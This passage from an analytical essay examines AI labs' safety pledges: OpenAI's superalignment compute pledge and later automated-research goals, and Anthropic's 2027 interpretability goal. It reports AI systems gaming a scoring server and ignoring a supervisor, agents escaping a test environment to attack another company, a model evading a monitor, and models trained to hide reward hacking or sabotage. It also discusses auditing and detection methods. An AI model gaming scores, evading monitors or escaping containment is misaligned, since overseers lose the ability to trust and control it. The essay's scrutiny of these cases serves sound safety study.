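Kahn's sources were anonymous and knew the team's work well, so some of them may have had a stake in the dispute. Most research groups want more chips than they get, so refused requests are weak evidence by themselves. The sources all agreed about the total, which is stronger evidence. They also had reason to be careful, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

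Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Nine months earlier, he had told Wiblin he was pretty confident of getting even more than the 20% if the team had a good plan for using it. Sutskever gave a different reason for his own departure in a 2025 deposition, quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, saying he had "a big new vision".

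OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Most of the company's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment in 2023, so this broke up that group too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach with more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing and less on theoretical work about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training the next model may find it easier to get their methods used, but they may also be drawn into work for the next release. After the change, no team had the four-year goal as its main job.

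### The 2024 letter and the redefined pledge

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating.

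Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold the commitment. He described it as at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured, for AI safety, over several years, and wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He did not say how much OpenAI had spent so far. Altman made a similar statement the next day in a post quoted by NDTV (2024). The versions differ in ways that are easy to miss:

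| Version | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for one team. The company called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" in 2023 but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin more explicitly that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". Another group might use much of it to scale up a method his team had developed. He said this long before any public dispute, so it can't have been an excuse.

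The change from superintelligence alignment to AI safety is harder to defend. In the original announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and deal with misuse, bias and other risks. Under Kwon's wording, those existing efforts could count towards the 20%.

Suppose OpenAI owed 20 units of compute and used 2 on aligning superintelligence and 18 on the safety of current products. It would have delivered a tenth of the 2023 promise but all of the 2024 version. It might have used those 18 units the same way without any promise. The true figures could be better or worse, and OpenAI has not published them.

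Redefining a promise lets a lab change what it does without announcing a change, which makes outsiders less likely to see a failure (a lower *q* in the switching model). But the lab also loses the chance to convince outsiders of its reasons for the change. OpenAI could have cited new information, as the president did in Levy and colleagues' experiment. For example, it could have said that work on current models now looked more useful than a separate programme on future ones, which is close to what Altman and Brockman had suggested in May. Kwon instead claimed that the commitment had always been broad, which implied that there was no change to explain.

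This probably makes later pledges less valuable, including sincere ones, because readers learn to look for qualifications that could later limit what was promised. OpenAI could have avoided most of the confusion by stating a minimum amount of compute for each year and listing the kinds of work that counted.

The Superalignment team came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, said the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Neither account includes a figure for the team's compute. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict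 sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the case was about the company's mission, not the 20% pledge, so the verdict is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept it.

### Was OpenAI locked in?

The evidence on resources strongly suggests that the pledge did too little to bind OpenAI. The Superalignment team almost certainly received much less compute than its members expected. Whether OpenAI as a whole has met the pledge depends on which work counts towards it. Under the pledge's literal wording, the company has until July 2027 to meet it.

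OpenAI had little evidence against the agenda. The poor results on predicting human preferences suggested that existing methods would not be enough, but the team had said so from the start. Burns and colleagues also found their results encouraging overall. Ten months was too short to learn whether an automated alignment researcher would work.

The superalignment programme ended too soon for the kind of lock-in that worries critics. OpenAI closed the team less than a quarter of the way to its deadline, so the announcement did not force the company to keep the programme going. OpenAI may have kept the promised method after closing the team, since it later set new goals for automating research.

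OpenAI was fairly open about reorganising the researchers, but it never said that it was revising the compute pledge. That suggests it expected a revision to do some harm to its reputation. This concern led OpenAI to keep defending the 20% in public, but apparently didn't persuade it to give the team the promised compute.

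## What OpenAI promised next, 2024 to 2026

The plan to automate alignment research outlasted the team OpenAI set up to carry it out. Jan Leike took the plan to Anthropic, and OpenAI later set target dates for a broader version of it, building an AI system that can do AI research in general.

### Safety teams formed and dissolved

OpenAI lost many of the people who might have continued the work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and critic of the company who had left it that April. He thought about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

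Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and the company moved the AGI Readiness team into other departments. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving and wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI.

The head of the Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, left the post in July 2024, and the replacement left it in spring 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under one staff committee, whose chair changes every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Several teams now shared the preparedness work.

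In September 2024, Altman announced another team, Mission Alignment, to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had reassigned the team's seven employees and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

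OpenAI does not appear to have given AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment a public deadline or a share of compute, so closing them broke no specific promise. Some of the safety work may well have continued in other departments, where it is harder to follow, even from inside the company. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was never clear which promises OpenAI had made or whether it had kept them.

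### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 "to continue the superalignment mission", as he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which had all been part of OpenAI's plan.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which they gave AI agents a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both safety researchers who had left OpenAI in 2024, were co-authors.

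The researchers used two small models, one with about 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with about 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers.

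Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. They could send predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap they had recovered. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

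The comparison with people favors the agents, which could invent new methods while the two researchers were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, and with enough attempts some will score well by luck. Results on other tasks are therefore a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

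Some agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. This is a mild version of a worry Filan raised with Leike in 2023, that an AI able to do alignment research might already need careful supervision.

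Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack. The experiment therefore supports only part of the 2023 plan, which also relied on AI for problems where people struggle to tell good work from bad.

An August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used problems that public tests already measure. Agents trained small models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For all ten, the top method also helped on a test the agents had not seen. The researchers collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with AI safety experience, and the agents beat the best human idea on each. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Anthropic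 called the results "early positive signals" and had not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

### Why the agenda outlived the promise

OpenAI's promise did not oblige Anthropic to do any of this, so a more likely explanation is that the researchers still believed in the agenda and had the skills to pursue it. The announcement may have helped indirectly by drawing people to the idea in 2023 and tying Leike's reputation to it. But if it had been the main thing sustaining the agenda, the work should have been most likely to survive at OpenAI, where the team lost its leaders and never got the compute it expected.

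If researchers' beliefs and skills sustain an agenda, closing a team may only move the agenda to another lab. That is good if the agenda is promising. If it isn't, researchers could stay locked into it at a lab that never promised anything, and outsiders would have no announcement to alert them. The results so far are encouraging enough that it seems reasonable for Anthropic to persist with the agenda.

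### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

On 28 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a description of the second system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", a warning that leaves OpenAI with less to lose if it does fail.

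OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had used a similar standard in March, when he spoke of tasks that would take a person a few days in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). The September definition does not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

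OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had completed the tasks its researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But the longest tasks for which the text gives results would take a person only four to eight hours, and over half of the successes in that group needed at least one human intervention.

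OpenAI published further results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

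The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 35%. If they switch to four easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 50%, even though the agents are no better.

OpenAI's claim to have met its goal is plausible. An agent that completes only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks by itself could still count as an intern, since interns need supervision. But OpenAI was judging its own goal, and the definition covers what the system can do, not how often it must succeed. One successful three-day task would arguably be enough, so it is hard to know what would have counted as missing the goal.

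There is better evidence that researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and in November researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. In 2023 Leike had wanted to concentrate on automating that judgment, but OpenAI's intern has so far mostly done the engineering.

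### Comparing the two promises

| | 2023 pledge | 2025 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | An automated research intern, then an automated AI researcher |
| Deadline | Mid-2027 | September 2026 and March 2028 |
| Compute | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs for the intern |
| Who judges success | OpenAI and, in part, outside researchers | OpenAI |
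| Position in December 2026 | Team closed in 2024, compute spending unpublished | First goal met by OpenAI's own measure, second still ahead |

The 2025 goals also had much more commercial value. The Information described AI that can improve itself through research as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Bellan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI announced the goals on the day it finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation.

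OpenAI would therefore probably have built research agents even without announcing them. In the switching model, the value of the announced agenda (*a*) was already higher than the value of the alternatives (*b*), so the company had no reason to switch even if there were no penalty for doing so. Keeping such a goal provides little evidence about reputational pressure. The superalignment pledge was a harder test because it required OpenAI to set aside compute that other teams wanted.

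Two cases can't establish that OpenAI keeps the promises that suit its business, though that may be true. These two also differ in difficulty. An intern-level system was less than a year away when Altman announced it, whereas nobody knew in 2023 whether anyone could solve superintelligence alignment in four years.

### Whether the new goals also serve safety

The best reply is that the later goals continue the safety agenda in another form. OpenAI makes this case, writing that it pursues automated research "in part because automated research could help us solve alignment" and that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki lists building such a system and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the company's first priority. He also argues that alignment has usually advanced together with AI in general. For example, researchers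 could only start monitoring models' written reasoning once models began reasoning in writing.

Anthropic's experiments give this reply some support. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, so progress on general research skills can clearly help with at least some alignment problems. But automation could still speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if a lab gave both the same number of agents. Agents do best when there is a score to improve, and Anthropic says that alignment research involves "fuzzier" problems more often than capabilities research does.

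OpenAI also doesn't say in either of its September posts how much of its compute goes to alignment, but it does describe how compute moved after a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it put extra security restrictions on one of them, GPT-6 Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but training of other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI was willing to accept some disruption for safety. Reserving a share of compute for alignment, as many people thought OpenAI had promised in 2023, would have limited this kind of shift to other models.

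Pachocki argues in the essay that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this argument circular. It could still be right if defensive uses arrive before dangerous ones. Pachocki is not confident enough to recommend full speed, and writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at that pace for much longer.

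The 2028 goal could become a case of lock-in if the evidence came to favour stopping and OpenAI carried on. The company has left open the option of stopping, since it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and says that going ahead must depend on keeping human control. But if it did carry on, its wish to stay at the frontier could explain the decision by itself, so it would be hard to show that Altman's announcement had made any difference.

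## Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

Two years before Anthropic set a public deadline for interpretability, its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and promised, "we'll change directions if we see evidence that other work is more promising!" In the switching model, such a promise should make a reversal easier, because a company can cite it when evidence leads it to change direction. Amodei's 2025 essay does not repeat the promise.

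### One bet among several

Anthropic didn't know in 2023 how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three possibilities. Existing training techniques might already be nearly good enough. The problem might be hard but solvable, in which case the company would try to find better techniques and spread them. Or it might be practically impossible, in which case Anthropic would gather evidence that could persuade others to stop. What the company called its portfolio of projects included scalable oversight, research on how models generalise, and tests for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic thought scaling up supervision might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities and remain safe.

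In this plan, interpretability was mainly meant to check the results. A model that behaves well even in tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving may be aligned, or it may be pretending to be. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. So although interpretability was only one of several approaches, the company had no obvious substitute if it failed. That is a reason, separate from reputation, to keep funding it through disappointing results.

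Interpretability also became part of Anthropic's public image. Its researchers made a version of Claude with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) compared a new Anthropic tool for studying a model's reasoning to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use to study the brain. A month later, Amodei wrote about an "MRI for AI". Interpretability is easier to explain to people outside the field than most safety methods, which probably made it attractive as a public goal.

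### The argument for a deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued for a faster research effort roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't explain in detail why a model makes a particular choice.
2. This makes deception and some other dangers hard to rule out. For example, developers only discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, when somebody tries it.
3. Interpretability has started to work. For example, researchers can watch a model that is looking for the capital of the state containing Dallas activate the concept "Texas" and then "Austin".
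4. AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and it would be unacceptable to deploy it without understanding how it works.
5. Interpretability therefore has to speed up. Democracies should also restrict chip exports to China to get further ahead in AI, and could then use part of their lead to give interpretability more time.

The third step is the weakest, because following a few of a model's thoughts is far from finding out what is wrong with it. Amodei acknowledged a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value", but still wrote that Anthropic was doubling down on interpretability and had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027".

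Anthropic could miss this goal without breaking a promise. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean by the end of 2026 or by the end of 2027. Amodei's forecast was more cautious than the goal. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, which means by some point between 2030 and 2035.

Anthropic's goal and its chief executive's forecast may describe different achievements, because a tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still fail on much more advanced ones. If they describe the same achievement, Anthropic aimed to reach it more than two years before the earliest date in the forecast.

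Amodei seems to have chosen the date based on when he thought the world would need a tool for detecting model problems, whereas OpenAI's superalignment team chose a deadline it thought it could meet. A deadline based on need can still push researchers to act. But missing it would be weak evidence about whether interpretability works, because Amodei had not confidently predicted that the research would be ready in time.

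### Who could hold Anthropic to it

Amodei wrote for several audiences at once, and each could reasonably expect something different from the company.

| Audience | What Amodei asked for or offered | What they could hold Anthropic to |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and possible recruits | Work on interpretability, including in open jobs at Anthropic | Continuing to hire and spend as a company that is "doubling down" |
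| Rival labs | Put more resources into interpretability, or risk Anthropic gaining a commercial advantage | Investing as much as it urged them to |
| Governments | Require labs to disclose their safety practices, and control chip exports | Disclosing how it uses interpretability to test its own models |
| Customers | Explanations of AI decisions, in industries that value them | Products that provide such explanations |

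These groups got little they could enforce. Anthropic gave no baseline in staff or compute for "doubling down." A customer would need a contract to hold Anthropic to its commitment. A government could pass a law forcing Anthropic to disclose its practices, but Amodei opposed legally requiring labs to scan their models at this stage because it was unclear what the law should require.

Amodei thought brain-scan-style tests would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy for managing catastrophic risk. This is the easiest statement in the essay to check, because outsiders can look for such tests in the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. The reports would show whether the company uses interpretability, but not how many problems it misses.

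### How to test the goal

Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems" for the 2027 goal. A fair test would need at least a list of problems, a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a comparison with methods that don't look inside the model. Anthropic set a narrower interpretability target in its 2026 roadmap.

Amodei hoped that a scan would eventually reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that allow jailbreaks, and a model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. It matters which problems a tool detects, because some are much more important than others. A tool that found nine harmless quirks but missed one plan for sabotage would still have detected 90% of the problems by a simple count.

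Researchers also need to know which examples really are problems, and this is especially hard for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of criticising certain people. If a deception detector does not flag this case, researchers cannot tell whether it has made a mistake.

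Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to lie, but Smith and colleagues point out that the model may then only be playing a role. This problem makes it hard for a lab to show that any detector is reliable, whether the detector uses interpretability or behavioural methods such as simply questioning the model.

Researchers can get around the labelling problem by planting flaws in models, so that they know what is there, but this can give a misleading detection rate. Suppose a lab plants 50 problems in test models and its detector finds 40 of them (80%). Suppose also that ordinary training has left 20 natural problems in the lab's own models, and the detector finds 5 of those (25%). The detector has then found 45 of the 70 problems (64%), which counts as most, but it has missed three-quarters of the natural problems, which are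 the kind in the models the public uses.

The overall figure depends on the mix of problems. If *p* is the share that researchers planted, the detection rate is

0.80 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*),

which is more than half whenever *p* is above about 0.45. The lab could therefore meet the goal on paper by planting slightly under half of its test problems. In practice, its position would be even worse, because it would not know that there were 20 natural problems. It could work out the 80% but not the 25%.

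These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that planted problems can be unusually easy to detect from a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's internal activity before and after this training, using the first few words of random web text. The differences pointed to the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

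Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. The traces therefore seem to come from how researchers plant behaviours, so a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may not leave them.

False alarms could make a detector useless even if it finds a fair number of problems. Suppose the lab checks for 1,000 possible problems, 20 of which are real. If the detector catches 5 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 5 true alarms and 49 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten leads to a real problem. If behavioural tests had already found four of those five problems, interpretability would have added only one.

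Amodei also wanted scans to be an independent check on training. If developers train a model directly on the results of a scan, or keep adjusting the training until the scan finds no problems, the model may pass the scan but still have problems. A lab that keeps its scans independent in this way can scan a production model only sparingly, which limits the evidence it can gather about the scan's accuracy.

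### The auditing exercise

The most relevant evidence in the essay is an Anthropic exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and four "blue teams" tried to identify it. The flaw was an objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the people who set the task wanted, and the model's developers had trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams succeeded.

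Three of the four teams found the flaw, but they were all looking for the same flaw in the same model. The result therefore indicates how many teams could find that flaw, not how many flaws a team could find, so it isn't a 75% detection rate in the sense that matters for the 2027 goal. The teams also knew that something was wrong, whereas a lab checking a new model has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

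Amodei wrote that some teams "productively applied" interpretability tools. The phrase could mean the tools were essential or that they helped people reach an answer they would have found anyway.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, report that an agent solved it 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to this success. This supports Amodei's view that looking inside a model can help. However, the agents sometimes struggled in ways that people wouldn't, so the tools may have mattered less to the human teams.

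*AuditBench* includes a much broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one with different sets of tools.

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool used a second AI to write many pieces of text for the model to continue, and raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models that had received the stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

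The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviours from invented documents describing those behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues based this technique on the earlier exercise with human auditors, which Amodei cited, so interpretability may have had fairly favourable conditions in that exercise.

But the *AuditBench* results partly reflect the agent's limits. In one case, a tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant because the model was faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same information. The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, because the agent could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

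Another Anthropic experiment did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. A researcher reviewed an automated agent's findings from testing the models' behaviour and judged all five models correctly within two hours. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's own reports and scores.

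These results suggest that behavioural testing is a strong competitor for finding most problems. But the saboteurs were not trying to hide, so the results don't show whether it would work on a model that conceals its aims well. In 2023, Anthropic singled out that case as the one where other methods would probably fail.

### The objections of May 2025

Neel Nanda, who runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a widely read objection in a personal capacity within weeks of the essay, titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that current lines of research, whether or not they use interpretability, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems.

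Nanda once believed the usual argument for interpretability, that a clever AI can fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He came to think that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss some features and mislabel others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. They learn something important if they find a mechanism for deception, but it is harder to prove that a model has none, because they may have overlooked it.

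Nanda and Amodei disagree less than Nanda's title suggests. Nanda wanted something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from a superintelligent system, while Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems. Nanda also thought interpretability was worth funding as one of several layers of defence. Amodei wrote in a footnote that interpretability was not Anthropic's only tool for reducing risk, and Nanda later acknowledged in a note that Amodei's essay did not go as far as calling it the only reliable path.

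They still seem to disagree about how much a clean scan should reassure a lab about to release a model. One could reply to Nanda that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. But this would require far more complete explanations than anyone has produced. Nanda's team later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

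Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything. It will probably omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

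They also thought the field had a poor record. One popular technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, but its results barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In another project, researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in a single task, and those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

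Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models, but they preferred to study patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks had helped develop. Amodei's goal refers to "interpretability" without specifying the mechanistic kind, so Anthropic could in principle meet it with representation engineering.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, answered this kind of scepticism in August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), though he did not name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argued that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. He added that interpretability had helped researchers design better models, including a 2013 image classifier that beat the best existing ones.

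But Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, conceded that it had not come close to making AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in the fix. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. His position fits Amodei's 5–10 year bet better than the 2027 goal.

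Almost all of these objections are about the method, and they would apply equally if Amodei had given no date. Hendrycks and Hiscott came closest to objecting to the announcement itself when they wrote that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record, and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership" and associated grantmakers. They worried that the company's enthusiasm would influence how other people spend their time and money, which is reasonable because the essay urged academics, neuroscientists and rival labs to take up the same work. A doctoral student who chose the subject because of the essay may find it much harder to switch than Anthropic, which can reassign its staff.

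The deadline also creates a risk that the critics did not raise. A team with about two years to show that it can detect most problems has a reason to concentrate on planted flaws, because it can measure what share of them it finds. Natural problems matter more, but the team could work on them for the whole period and still not know what share it had found.

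## Who checks the labs' promises, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI never published figures for its 20% pledge, and Anthropic named no outside judge for its 2027 interpretability goal. In the switching model, a lab loses little by dropping a promise if outsiders are unlikely to notice (a low *q*) or can't do much about it (a low *h*). Since 2023, academics, campaigners, the state of California and Anthropic's investors have gained some ability to check labs' promises, though mostly not those about research.

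### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the month it announced Superalignment, OpenAI joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The seventh commitment was to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. Under it, companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research, among other things. The White House set no amount, deadline or penalty, and did not arrange for anyone to monitor the companies.

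Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the original wording, and gave a company a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Only disclosures made by the end of 2024 counted, so a company that had done the work but not disclosed it by then got no point. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases.

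The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers and Apple, which came last, did as follows:

| Company | All 30 indicators | Points for the research commitment (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google | 77% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3 |
| Amazon | 67% | 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 3 |
| Apple | 13% | 2 |

The last column is a poor measure of AI safety research because only one of its four points is for advancing it. Twelve of the 16 companies earned that point, including every company in the table. The other three points are for empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, which is why Anthropic scored below Meta.

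To earn the point, a company had to produce research, or research tools, for implementing safeguards and running safety evaluations. Scale AI got it for a single benchmark about weapons of mass destruction. Adobe did not get it because its research was about fairness, which Wang and colleagues did not count as AI safety.

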